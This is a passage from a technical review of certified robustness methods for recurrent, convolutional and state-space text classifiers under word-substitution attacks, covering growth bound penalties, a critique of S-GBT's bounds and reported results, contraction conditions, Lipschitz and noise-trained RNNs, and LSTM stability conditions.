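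In this example, smaller weights lower the GBM penalty and also make a bound for the whole review possible. But lowering the penalty does not always help bound the whole sequence. The forget gate enters the GBM only after multiplication by the output gate, so a network can reduce M_c by closing its output gates while its forget gates stay near 1. The spectral radius of a nonnegative matrix is at least as large as its largest diagonal entry, so if D contains a 0.99, the spectral radius is at least 0.99, however small M_c is. The section on stability penalties describes conditions for LSTMs that do cover whole sequences.

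### From the hidden state to the label

The GBM also stops short of the final layer. Write w_yk for the weight that connects hidden unit k to label y. The lead of label y over label j can then shrink by at most

Σ_k |w_yk − w_jk| · |Δh_k|

where k runs over the final hidden states of both reading directions. The label is safe if its lead over every other label is larger than this sum.

Suppose the final layer of the one-unit network with halved weights has no offset and classifies a review as positive when the hidden value is above zero. The prediction is then provably safe if the hidden value is more than 0.147 away from zero. Using only the last cell's word entry would lower this threshold to 0.037, which could certify reviews that an attacker can flip.

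The bound for the convolutional network is closer to a complete proof. Its matrix covers all the words at once, so the bound doesn't have to be chained across steps, and the proof lacks only the final layer and the comparison of scores. The bound for the BERT classifier is further from a proof, because the GBM covers only the layers after BERT, and replacing one word can change BERT's output at every position in the review.

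Bouri and Saoud's appendix uses the largest entry of M as a Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. The first section showed that this fails for F(x) = x_1 + x_2, and the error can produce false certificates. Suppose F is the score, positive scores give the label "positive", and the input is (0.08, 0.08). The score is 0.16 and the largest entry is 1, so using that entry as the constant would certify every change of less than 0.16 per coordinate. But lowering both coordinates by 0.1 brings the score to −0.04 and flips the label. The correct constant is the row sum, 2, which certifies changes of less than 0.08 per coordinate.

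### When the penalty falls but the sensitivity does not

For S4, the penalty can rank networks in the wrong order. A layer with a single state and D = 0 has the penalty |CB| + |CA|, where A, B, C and D are now the layer's own parameters.

The effect of a change over a whole sequence depends on A in a different way. If every input rises by the same small amount, the output changes by CB(1 + A + A² + …) times that amount, which approaches CB/(1 − A) for A between 0 and 1. With positive B and C, this limit is also the layer's gain, the largest ratio of total output change to total input change over a sequence. The next table compares the two quantities, again calculated rather than measured, for three choices of parameters.

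| A | B | C | GBM penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 100 |

Raising A from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the layer 50 times as sensitive over a long sequence, but increases the penalty by only a third. The one-step bound counts the old state's influence once, but the network applies that influence again at every step. At A = 0.99, a review of 512 words, the maximum length in the experiments, is long enough for the output change to exceed 99 times the input change.

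The layers in the second and third rows compute the same function, because the state in the third row is ten times as large and C shrinks it by the same factor. Yet the penalty falls from 1.99 to 1.10, below the penalty for the far less sensitive layer in the first row. A penalty on |CB|/(1 − |A|) would not change under this rescaling.

Bouri and Saoud's training set-up doesn't prevent this rescaling, because it applies no weight decay to B or C. Part of the fall in the S4 network's total from 7,375 to 4,219 may therefore be due to rescaling. Rescaling can't explain the gains under attack, because it leaves every prediction unchanged.

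## Adding a bound on second derivatives: the smooth growth bound tensor

The growth bound matrix (GBM) limits how steeply a network's outputs respond to its inputs, but not how quickly that steepness changes as the inputs vary. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, June 2026) adds a second penalty that limits this change, called curvature. It reports accuracy under attack of up to 92.4%, well above the scores for GBM. However, the bound printed in the paper is never tighter than the GBM bound, and the reported gain seems to come from a different way of counting.

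### Why curvature might matter

Changing one word can alter the effect of changing another. Suppose an LSTM's forget gate is 0.5 and the old cell value is 1, so their product is 0.5. Replacing a late word raises the gate to 0.6, which adds 0.1 to the product. Replacing an early word raises the cell value to 1.2, which also adds 0.1. But making both replacements gives 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, an increase of 0.22. The extra 0.02 comes from the interaction between the two changes. It equals the change in the gate (0.1) times the change in the cell value (0.2) times the mixed second derivative, which is 1 for a product.

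A greedy attack such as PWWS can miss such interactions, while PSO searches over whole combinations of word substitutions. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud therefore expect a bound on second derivatives to help most against PSO.

### The tensor and the loss

A smooth growth bound tensor is a three-dimensional array T with

|∂²F_i/∂x_j∂x_k(x)| ≤ T_ijk

for every output i, every pair of input coordinates j and k, and every x in the domain. For the 64-unit LSTM, T has about 11.7 million entries, compared with 27,392 in the GBM.

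Training minimises

(cross-entropy) + β · Σ_ij M_ij + γ · Σ_ijk T_ijk

The weights β and γ set the strength of the two penalties. The best results on IMDB came from β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3 for both the LSTM and the convolutional network.

### A bound that the extra term makes looser

Proposition 1 of *S-GBT* limits the effect of an input change δ:

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

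The proof uses Taylor's theorem to split the change into a linear term and a quadratic remainder. The linear term contains the derivatives at the original input x, which may be far below their maximum, but the proof replaces them with M, the maximum over the whole domain. By the mean value theorem, M|δ| already bounds the entire change, so adding the quadratic term can only loosen the bound. The proposition is true, but it does not give the "tighter certified robustness" claimed in the abstract.

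Keeping the actual derivatives gives a bound that can be much tighter:

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j |∂F_i/∂x_j(x)| |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

For F = tanh at x = 2, with a change of up to 0.1, M = 1 because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, and T = 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770 because the second derivative never exceeds that in absolute value. The slope at x = 2 is only 0.071.

| Bound | Limit on the change |
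|---|---|
| GBM, M = 1 | 0.1000 |
| Proposition 1, M = 1 and T = 0.770 | 0.1038 |
| slope at x = 2, T = 0.770 | 0.0109 |
| GBM computed only for inputs between 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.0086 |
| slope at x = 2, T computed only for inputs between 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.0079 |
| largest true change | 0.0078 |

Using the slope at the actual input makes the bound nine times tighter. A GBM computed for a narrow range gives a slightly tighter bound than that, without second derivatives. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using information about the particular input, and bounding second derivatives is only one way to use it.

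The local bound is not always the better one. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, give the exact condition for networks with one output and changes measured by Euclidean length. The local bound is tighter for changes up to

2 · (Lipschitz constant − length of the gradient at x) / (Lipschitz constant of the gradient)

For tanh at x = 2, this is 2 · (1 − 0.071)/0.770 ≈ 2.4. At x = 0 it is zero because the slope there is already at its maximum. Entesari and Fazlyab compute several bounds and keep the smallest.

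They also use the actual second derivatives at x and bound how fast these change. They tested this on a small tanh network that steers a drone, with a verifier that splits the input region into pieces until the bounds are tight enough. At the looser of two tolerances, the number of pieces fell from 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At the stricter tolerance, the number of pieces fell from 1.6 million to 435,000, but the time hardly changed because each piece took longer.

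### From curvature to a certificate

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, turn the local bound into a certified radius. If the winning label leads by m, the gradient of this lead has size g, and K limits the curvature, the radius is

(√(g² + 2Km) − g) / K

Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when tanh(x) is above 0.9. At x = 2, tanh(x) exceeds this threshold by 0.064. The Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies changes in x below 0.064, and Proposition 1 certifies changes below 0.063. The formula above gives 0.326, and the label changes when x falls by 0.528.

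A curvature penalty can also raise certified accuracy. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained feed-forward networks with such a penalty to recognise handwritten digits, and computed a separate certificate for each image. Certified accuracy was 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% for networks with two, three and four layers, while methods based on interval bounds reached about 45% for all three. *S-GBT* contains no certificates for individual texts.

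### The LSTM formula and its missing terms

For one hidden unit, write o for the output gate and c for the new cell value, with subscripts j and k for derivatives with respect to two input coordinates. The hidden value is o · tanh(c), and its second derivative is

o_jk tanh(c) + (o_j c_k + o_k c_j) tanh′(c) + o c_j c_k tanh″(c) + o c_jk tanh′(c)

The first term comes from the curvature of the output gate, and the second from the gate and the cell value changing together. The third comes from the curvature of tanh, and the last from the curvature of the cell value itself. The algorithm bounds this expression with intervals, as it does for the GBM. It takes tanh″ to lie between −4/3 and 4/3 and σ″ between −1/6 and 1/6. Both ranges are valid but about 1.7 times as wide as necessary.

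The printed formulas for individual blocks of T have a more serious problem, because they leave out terms. Consider the block that pairs a word coordinate with the old cell value. The derivative of the hidden value with respect to the old cell value is

σ(a_o) · σ(a_f) · tanh′(c)

The word affects all three factors, so differentiating again gives three terms. The printed formulas include only the term from differentiating tanh′(c). One of the two missing terms is the interaction between the forget gate and the cell value, as in the example at the start of this section.

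In the one-unit LSTM from the section on computing the GBM, the true mixed derivative is 0.25 when the word, the old hidden value and the old cell value are all zero, but the printed formulas give 0. If the input ranges are narrow around this point, the entry of T is far too small, so the tensor is not a valid bound. The program may still compute the correct terms, since the general formula in the proof includes one of the two.

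The tensor also covers only the last cell in each reading direction. It limits how the last word interacts with the states that earlier words produced, but not how two earlier words interact in producing those states.

### The convolutional formula and its kinks

For the convolutional network, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud replace ReLU with tanh, because the second derivative of ReLU is zero wherever it exists. The tensor is then

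T_ijk = 0.770 · M_ij · M_ik

where M_ij and M_ik are the largest relevant filter weights, as in the GBM. The tensor therefore contains no information that the matrix lacks. Summing over j and k gives 0.770 times the square of row i's sum, so the second penalty simply puts more pressure on filters with large total weight.

This shortcut avoids building an array with about 9 trillion entries, but the penalty can be very large. The unpenalised convolutional network in Bouri and Saoud's experiments had a GBM total of 10,475 across 384 filters. For a tanh network with the same total, the tensor's entries would add up to at least 220,000. Such a strong penalty may help explain why clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 90.2% with GBM to 79.4%. The switch to tanh may also have contributed, but the results table includes no tanh network trained without the second penalty.

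Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each filter across the text, causes another difficulty. Suppose two windows of the text have values of 0.5 and 0.4 before tanh, and a word appears only in the second. Max-pooling keeps the first window's value, so the gradient with respect to that word is zero. If replacing the word raises the second window's value to 0.7, max-pooling keeps that value instead, and the output rises from 0.462 to 0.604, an increase of 0.142. With a filter weight of 1, the local bound on this increase is only ½ · 0.770 · 0.3² ≈ 0.035.

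The local bound fails here because the gradient jumps when a different window takes over, and Taylor's theorem does not cover such jumps. Proposition 1 still holds, but only because its GBM term already allows a change of 0.3. *S-GBT* recommends smooth activations and average pooling in its limitations section, but the network in its experiments uses max-pooling.

In a linear layer such as S4, all second derivatives are zero, so the extra penalty has no effect. The tensor also adds nothing to a certificate for such a layer, because the layer's gradient is the same for every input.

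### The results on a common scale

*S-GBT* defines accuracy under attack as the share of 1,000 texts, all classified correctly before the attack, that stay correct. This accuracy can therefore be higher than clean accuracy, which is measured on all texts. On Yahoo! Answers, the convolutional network reached 90.7% under PSO, compared with 67.3% for GBM, although its clean accuracy was only 63.3%.

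Bouri and Saoud instead sampled 1,000 test texts at random and defined the measure as plain prediction accuracy under attack, which suggests that their scores count all sampled texts. Li and colleagues use almost the same definition, and their figures fit this interpretation. One of their classifiers had 94.4% clean accuracy, and TextFooler succeeded against 58.9% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. That leaves 38.8% of all texts still classified correctly, close to the 38.6% they report. The scores for the other defences come from Yang and colleagues, who also attacked random samples, so the S-GBT table appears to mix two measures.

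Multiplying an S-GBT score by clean accuracy converts it to a share of all texts, and dividing a GBM score by clean accuracy converts it to a share of correctly classified texts. The next table shows both conversions, assuming that the GBM scores are computed over all sampled texts and that the samples are typical of the test set.

| Network | Attack | S-GBT, of correct texts (reported) | GBM, of correct texts (converted) | S-GBT, of all texts (converted) | GBM, of all texts (reported) |
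|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | PWWS | 86.1% | 85.7% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | genetic | 85.6% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 77.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | PSO | 92.4% | 94.1% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, CNN | PWWS | 80.3% | 84.6% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| IMDB, CNN | genetic | 83.0% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| IMDB, CNN | PSO | 92.3% | 93.5% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo!, LSTM | PWWS | 88.0% | 91.8% | 58.4% | 67.0% |
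| Yahoo!, LSTM | genetic | 87.5% | 91.8% | 58.1% | 67.0% |
| Yahoo!, LSTM | PSO | 89.8% | 94.0% | 59.6% | 68.6% |
| Yahoo!, CNN | PWWS | 88.6% | 90.9% | 56.1% | 66.2% |
| Yahoo!, CNN | genetic | 89.0% | 90.8% | 56.3% | 66.1% |
| Yahoo!, CNN | PSO | 90.7% | 92.4% | 57.4% | 67.3% |

S-GBT's accuracy as a share of all texts is lower than GBM's in every row. The differences for the IMDB LSTM, whose clean accuracy was 88.4%, are small enough to be due to chance, but the other networks trail by 8 to 13 points. GBM also leads in eleven of the twelve rows on S-GBT's own measure, which ignores the loss of clean accuracy. On Yahoo! Answers, the convolutional network is about as accurate as one with interval training, which had 63.1% clean accuracy and 54.9% under PWWS.

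The conclusion depends on the first assumption. If the GBM scores also counted only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, S-GBT would be ahead for three of the four networks. The exception is the convolutional network on IMDB, where S-GBT would still classify fewer texts correctly overall under every attack because its clean accuracy is lower.

The results also give little support to the explanation based on word interactions. For the LSTMs and the Yahoo! convolutional network, the reported gains over GBM are about as large under the greedy PWWS attack as under PSO. Only the IMDB convolutional network gains clearly more under PSO (8.0 points, compared with 4.0 under PWWS).

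### Numbers that do not match

Two of the gains in the S-GBT table are wrong. For the convolutional network under PWWS, the table gives a gain of 5.7 points on IMDB, but the scores it lists differ by 4.0. On Yahoo! Answers, it gives 15.8 instead of 22.4, apparently because someone subtracted GBM's clean accuracy of 72.8% instead of its accuracy under attack, 66.2%.

On IMDB, the section on choosing β and γ gives a best score under PWWS of 82.0% for the LSTM and 86.1% for the convolutional network, but the main table gives 86.1% for the LSTM and 80.3% for the convolutional network. The section may have the two networks swapped, and its 82.0% may come from an earlier run of the convolutional network, since the printed gain of 5.7 equals 82.0 minus GBM's 76.3. Using 82.0% would raise the convolutional network's share of all texts from 63.8% to 65.1%, still 11 points below GBM.

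## Recurrent networks whose state map must shrink differences

The growth bound penalties lower the sensitivity of a single step but don't ensure that a change dies out over many steps. An older approach ensures this by requiring the state transition to bring any two hidden states closer together given the same input. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, trained networks under this requirement and measured how much performance they lost.

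### The contraction condition

Write φ(h, v) for the state transition. It is a contraction if there is a number λ below 1 with

‖φ(h, v) − φ(h′, v)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

for every pair of states h and h′ and every input v. In the plain network h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U v_t + b), the input and the offset are the same for both states, so the two sums inside tanh differ by W(h − h′). The matrix W can stretch a vector's Euclidean length by at most its largest singular value, ‖W‖. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so tanh cannot enlarge the difference any further. The network is therefore a contraction if ‖W‖ is below 1. For an activation function with slopes up to L, the condition is L‖W‖ < 1.

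Contraction also limits the effect of changed words. If each word vector changes by at most d in Euclidean length, then by the recursion from the first section the hidden state changes by at most ‖U‖d/(1 − λ), however long the text is. Miller and Hardt wanted contraction for a different reason, to prevent training gradients from exploding.

To enforce the condition by projection, the program computes the singular values of W after each gradient update and lowers any that are 1 or more to just below 1.

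Lowering the largest singular value can remove useful behaviour. In the linear network with the matrix [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]] from the first section, every change already fades eventually, but the largest singular value is 5.05. Lowering it to 1 gives approximately [[0.10, 0.99], [−0.04, 0.10]]. The projection cuts the large weight, as intended, but each unit now keeps only 10 per cent of its own value instead of 50.

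### A sufficient condition for the LSTM

The condition for the LSTM depends on f̄, the highest value that any forget gate can reach. For bounded weights and inputs, f̄ is below 1, so cell values that start at zero stay within 1/(1 − f̄). Write |U_i| for the largest row sum of absolute values in the input gate's hidden-state weights, and likewise for the other gates. Miller and Hardt require

|U_i| < 1 − f̄ and |U_o| < 1 − f̄

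|U_g| ≤ (1 − f̄)/4

|U_f| < (1 − f̄)²

A change in the old hidden state, measured by its largest coordinate, reaches the new states through four routes. Because the slope of σ is at most 1/4, each route multiplies the change by at most (1 − f̄)/4, and together they contribute less than 1 − f̄. The old cell state contributes at most f̄, so the total is below 1 and the LSTM is a contraction in the maximum norm. In Euclidean length, a difference may grow at first, but it shrinks after enough steps.

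To enforce this, Miller and Hardt clip every input coordinate to the range [−0.75, 0.75] and limit the forget gate's weights and offset so that f̄ stays below 0.64. They then rescale the rows of the other matrices so that row sums are at most 0.36 for the input and output gates and 0.091 for the candidate update. Rescaling rows takes less computation than finding singular values.

These limits make the LSTM forget quickly. The forget gates keep at most 64 per cent of a cell value at each step, so at most about 1 per cent remains after ten steps. Yet the contraction factor calculated from the same limits is about 0.997, which guarantees only that differences between states shrink by about 0.3 per cent per step. This guarantee is loose because the proof uses one number for both the cell state and the hidden state. A two-by-two matrix that tracks them separately gives a better rate, as the next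 section explains.

### What stability cost in practice

Miller and Hardt first tuned unconstrained single-layer networks for each task, then retrained them with projection and the same settings. The four tasks were predicting the next chord in Bach chorales, labelling the words of airline queries (for example, as departure city or departure time), predicting the next word of a text, and predicting its next character. Higher is better for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and lower is better for the other measures.

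| Task (measure) | Plain network, free | Plain network, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries (F1) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Requiring stability barely reduced the plain networks' performance. Miller and Hardt also call the LSTM's losses on language modelling small, but its perplexity rose by 18 per cent, and on character-level modelling the stable LSTM did no better than a stable plain network. Some of this loss may come from the strict row limits rather than from contraction itself, and some from settings that suited the unconstrained networks.

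Miller and Hardt argue that the true loss in performance from the constraint is smaller because the unconstrained LSTMs also behave like contractions on real text. Using inputs from the training data, they searched by gradient ascent for pairs of hidden states that moved apart as much as possible. Even the worst pairs they found were closer together after about 80 characters or 100 words. However, this search can miss worse pairs, so it gives only a lower limit on the contraction factor and cannot certify that the LSTMs are contractions.

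### How much a contraction can remember

If two texts differ only in one early word, the distance between their hidden states k steps after that word is at most λ^k times the distance just after it. The same limit applies to any information about that word that the network needs later.

A network that reads only the last k words can approximate a recurrent network whose state map multiplies differences between states by at most λ < 1 at each step. If a second copy of the recurrent network starts from a zero state k words before the current one, the original's state at that point has norm at most LB/(1 − λ), where B is the largest input norm and L is the Lipschitz constant of one step with respect to its input. After k steps, the two copies differ by at most λ^k·LB/(1 − λ). Because the second copy depends on only k words, it is equivalent to a feed-forward network with k layers that share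 their weights.

The next table shows the consequences for LB = 1. The window is the number of steps needed to bring the difference below 0.01. The last column is the factor 1/(1 − λ) from the bound on changed words.

| λ | Share of a difference left after 100 steps, at most | Window | Growth factor for repeated changes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 66 | 10 |
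| 0.99 | 37% | 917 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 11,508 | 1,000 |

A network that must remember something for hundreds of steps needs a λ close to 1, which makes the bound on its sensitivity very weak.

Miller and Hardt prove a similar result for training. If gradient descent starts both versions from the same weights and its step size falls as 1/t, the two trained networks make nearly the same predictions. The required window grows only logarithmically with the number of updates, but by their estimates it also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ)⁴, a factor of 100 million at λ = 0.99. In their simulations, the bound behind this result failed for constant step sizes.

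They conjecture that feed-forward networks can approximate any recurrent network trained in practice. Their language experiments are weak evidence for this, because training passed gradients back through only 35 words or 150 characters. The unconstrained networks therefore had little opportunity to learn to use information from further back.

### Chaotic systems

Contraction rules out some tasks altogether. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. For a recurrent network with state Jacobians J_1, J_2 and so on, it is the long-run limit of

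(1/T) · ln ‖J_T ⋯ J_2 J_1‖

and a chaotic system has a positive exponent. In a contraction, each Jacobian has a norm of at most λ, so the exponent is at most ln λ, which is negative. No contraction can therefore reproduce chaotic dynamics.

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, prove that removing the constraint brings back the original problem. The training gradients contain the same product of Jacobians, so in a chaotic network they always explode as sequences get longer. This holds for LSTMs as well as plain networks.

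Their remedy is to replace the network's hidden state at regular intervals during training with one calculated from the observed data, which also cuts the chain of Jacobians. They recommend an interval of ln 2 divided by the system's Lyapunov exponent, the time in which a small difference doubles. For temperature readings from Jena, Germany, with an exponent of about 0.017, this is 41 steps. On the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example, an LSTM reproduced the motion well with an interval of 30 steps but not with 5 or 200. Limiting the size of the gradients instead gave much worse results.

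*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) starts from the same result, that a network must itself be chaotic to reconstruct a chaotic system. The result's relevance to text is less clear. Mikhaeil and colleagues note that it may not be obvious how to define Lyapunov exponents for language.

### The Lipschitz recurrent network

Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to keep differences from growing without making them fade quickly. Their network follows a differential equation with a linear part and a tanh part:

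dh/dt = A h + tanh(W h + U v + b)

A numerical method turns this into discrete steps. The simplest version multiplies the right-hand side by a small time step and adds the result to the old state.

Both A and W have the form

(1 − β)(M + Mᵀ) + β(M − Mᵀ) − γI

where M is a trainable matrix and β and γ are settings. The first term is symmetric and makes states grow or shrink along fixed directions. The second is skew-symmetric, which means that transposing it reverses its sign, and on its own it only rotates states without changing their length. Raising β moves the matrix from the first kind towards the second, and γ adds a steady decay.

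For M = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], the formula gives [[−γ, 1], [1 − 2β, −γ]]. The symmetric part of this matrix has eigenvalues −γ ± (1 − β), so a linear system with this matrix shrinks all differences if γ > 1 − β. With γ = 0.1, this condition holds for β = 0.95 but not for β = 0.75. In general, the range of these eigenvalues is twice as wide as Erichson and colleagues state in their Proposition 1, which seems to be missing a factor of 2.

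For the full network, let a be the slowest rate at which the symmetric part of A shrinks a difference, and let w be the largest singular value of W. The tanh part can enlarge a difference at a rate of at most w, so the distance r between two solutions with the same input satisfies

dr/dt ≤ −(a − w)r

and decays exponentially if a is larger than w. This is the first of two stability conditions that Erichson and colleagues prove, using heavier tools from control theory. The second instead requires A and W to have compatible structures.

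The formula for A and W does not guarantee either condition. If β = 1 and γ is the same for both matrices, then a = γ and w ≥ γ, so the first condition always fails. Erichson and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may leave the stable region during training. They show that the relevant eigenvalues change slowly when β is near 1, but they do not project the weights back into that region.

The network was tested on a task that requires long memory. It received the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit image one at a time, then classified the digit. With 128 units, it reached 99.4% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for an LSTM. With the pixels in a fixed random order, it reached 96.3%, compared with 92.7% for the LSTM.

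Erichson and colleagues also attacked networks that read the same images in 98 steps of eight pixels. They used two attacks with full access to the gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the loss in several small steps, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer.

| Network | PGD | DeepFool, Euclidean length | DeepFool, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
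| tanh part only | 88.5% | 69.6% | 44.5% |
| tanh part only, skew-symmetric weights | 84.7% | 83.4% | 44.3% |
| Lipschitz network | 93.0% | 89.2% | 54.1% |

These scores are accuracy under attack, and nothing in the design certifies them. "Lipschitz" in the network's name refers to the tanh function, whose slope never exceeds 1. An ordinary tanh network has the same property. The name does not promise a small Lipschitz constant from inputs to outputs, even when the stability condition holds. For example, the one-unit network

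dh/dt = −h + tanh(0.99h + v)

satisfies the condition, since a = 1 and w = 0.99. Yet near zero, a small lasting change in v eventually moves h by about 100 times as much, because the network feeds 99 per cent of each change back into itself.

### Training with noise

In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state at every training step and turned it off for testing. *Noisin* (2018) had already added noise to the hidden states of LSTMs and shown that, under certain conditions, this amounts to an explicit penalty. Lim and colleagues' analysis connects the penalty to the state Jacobians.

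A linear network with one unit shows how this works. Let h_t = a·h_{t−1} + v_t + εξ_t, where the ξ_t are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. By the end of a long sequence, the noise has moved the state by

ε(ξ_T + aξ_{T−1} + a²ξ_{T−2} + …)

which has mean 0 and variance ε²/(1 − a²). For small ε, this adds about half the variance times the loss's second derivative to the average loss. Noise therefore penalises 1/(1 − a²), which rises from 1.33 at a = 0.5 to 50 at a = 0.99, far more than the one-step GBM penalty does.

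In the general case, Lim and colleagues find a penalty on the products of Jacobians from each step to the end of the sequence, again weighted by the curvature of the loss. A second term can be negative, but they show that it is negligible when the time steps are small.

The method was applied to the Lipschitz network and tested on the pixel-by-pixel digits. The results are averages over ten training runs, and the last row shows results under an attack that takes a single gradient step.

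| Test | Lipschitz network | With noise in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| 10% defective pixels | 73.5% | 85.5% |
| Gradient attack, up to 0.1 per pixel | 58.9% | 86.8% |

The noise clearly helped, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Lim and colleagues caution that it could weaken long-term memory, since it favours smaller Jacobians.

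#### Why an average gives no worst-case bound

Lim and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how far an input can move before its label changes. This limit depends on the largest Jacobian product over a convex region that contains all the inputs, but noise penalises the products only along the training sequences, where they can be much smaller. For example, tanh(100(x − 0.5)) has a slope of practically zero at the training inputs 0 and 1, so a penalty on the slopes there would be practically zero too. At x = 0.5 the slope is 100, and moving an input from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the output from −0.76 to 0.76.

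Penalising the squared entries of the Jacobian at each training text has the same weakness. More samples do not remove it unless one also bounds the second derivatives to limit how fast the Jacobian changes between samples.

Even at the training texts, the penalty from noise nearly vanishes where the network already classifies confidently, however large its Jacobians are. This is because the penalty shrinks with the curvature of the loss. For a two-label classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, so it is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

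Lim and colleagues also show that noise can stabilise an unstable network, but only while the noise is present. If a difference grows at a rate of 0.1, adding random fluctuations proportional to its size, with strength 0.5, lowers its long-run growth rate to 0.1 − 0.5²/2 = −0.025. The noise is off at test time, so the rate returns to 0.1.

### The return to hard constraints

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling*, object that the Lipschitz network lacks a theoretical guarantee of robustness. Their own network, designed to control chemical processes, is a plain recurrent network with ReLU activations. Their program sets negative weights to zero and divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value plus 0.001, so no matrix can enlarge a difference. The nonnegative weights also make the output a convex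 function of the inputs, which helps a controller find the best action.

This limits the effect of a change at one step, but repeated changes can still add up. If a recurrent matrix's largest singular value is 1 before the division, it is 0.999 afterwards, so the limit for a change repeated at every step is about 1,000 times the limit for a single change. A later section covers networks built to a prescribed gain, which constrain the accumulated effect directly.

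## Stability penalties for LSTM networks

Control engineers use LSTMs as models of physical plants. A controller computes its next action by running the network forward, so a wrong starting state or a faulty sensor reading must not corrupt every later prediction. Engineers therefore developed weight conditions that cover a whole sequence. Unlike the growth bound matrix, these conditions track both the cell state and the hidden state.

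### Limiting the size of one run

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, begin with input-to-state stability. A system has this property if the size of its state never exceeds the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting state and fades with time, and one that depends on the largest input. They also treat the candidate update's bias b_g as an input.

Their condition uses upper limits on the gates. If all inputs and hidden values lie between −1 and 1, a gate's pre-activation cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of its weights and offset. Write f̄, ī and ō for the resulting limits on the forget, input and output gates. Now add up the absolute values of all cell and hidden values. This total shrinks at every step, apart from what the inputs add, if

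(1 + ō)·f̄ < 1 and (1 + ō)·ī·(largest column sum of |U_g|) < 1

A gate limit computed this way is never below 0.5, so the first inequality holds only if f̄ is below two thirds. An LSTM that meets this bound retains less than 2 per cent of a cell value after ten steps.

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, track the cell state and the hidden state separately and obtain a milder condition:

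f̄ + ō·ī·‖U_g‖ < 1

where ‖U_g‖ is the largest singular value. Here f̄ can come close to 1 if ‖U_g‖ is small enough.

Bonassi and colleagues imposed their two inequalities as hard constraints on a five-unit LSTM that modelled a simulated reactor for controlling pH. They warn that the explicit bound on the network's outputs may be far too loose. They instead estimated a realistic output range from 2,964 random simulated runs, enough to state with very high confidence that at most 1 per cent of similar runs would leave it.

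### Comparing two runs

A single changed input can permanently affect an LSTM even if the network is input-to-state stable. One example is a one-unit LSTM whose forget and output gates are always 0.5. Its candidate update has a bias of 3 and no weights, so it is always tanh(3) ≈ 0.995, and its input gate is σ(40h + 20v − 10). This network meets both conditions above because U_g = 0 and f̄ = 0.5.

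While the input v is 0, the input gate stays almost closed and h stays near 0. A single input of 1 opens the gate and raises h to 0.38, which keeps the gate open after v returns to 0. h then settles at 0.48 and stays there. The state is bounded, but two runs that differ only in that input never converge.

Incremental input-to-state stability, the property that matters for altered text, rules this out. It requires the difference between any two runs to stay below the sum of two terms. The first depends on the difference between their starting states and fades over time, and the second depends on the largest difference between their inputs.

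### The two-by-two matrix

Terzi and colleagues derive a condition for it from the difference between two runs. With a prime for the second run, the cell states differ by

c_t − c′_t = f_t ⊙ (c_{t−1} − c′_{t−1}) + (f_t − f′_t) ⊙ c′_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ (g_t − g′_t) + (i_t − i′_t) ⊙ g′_t

Write p_t, q_t and d_t for the Euclidean lengths of the differences in cell state, hidden state and input. Let ḡ be the limit on the candidate update, so that cell values starting at zero stay within c̄ = īḡ/(1 − f̄). The slope of σ is at most ¼ and that of tanh at most 1, which gives

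p_t ≤ f̄·p_{t−1} + α·q_{t−1} + β·d_t

α = ¼·c̄·‖U_f‖ + ī·‖U_g‖ + ¼·ḡ·‖U_i‖

and β is the same sum with the input weights Θ in place of U. Splitting the hidden-state difference in the same way gives

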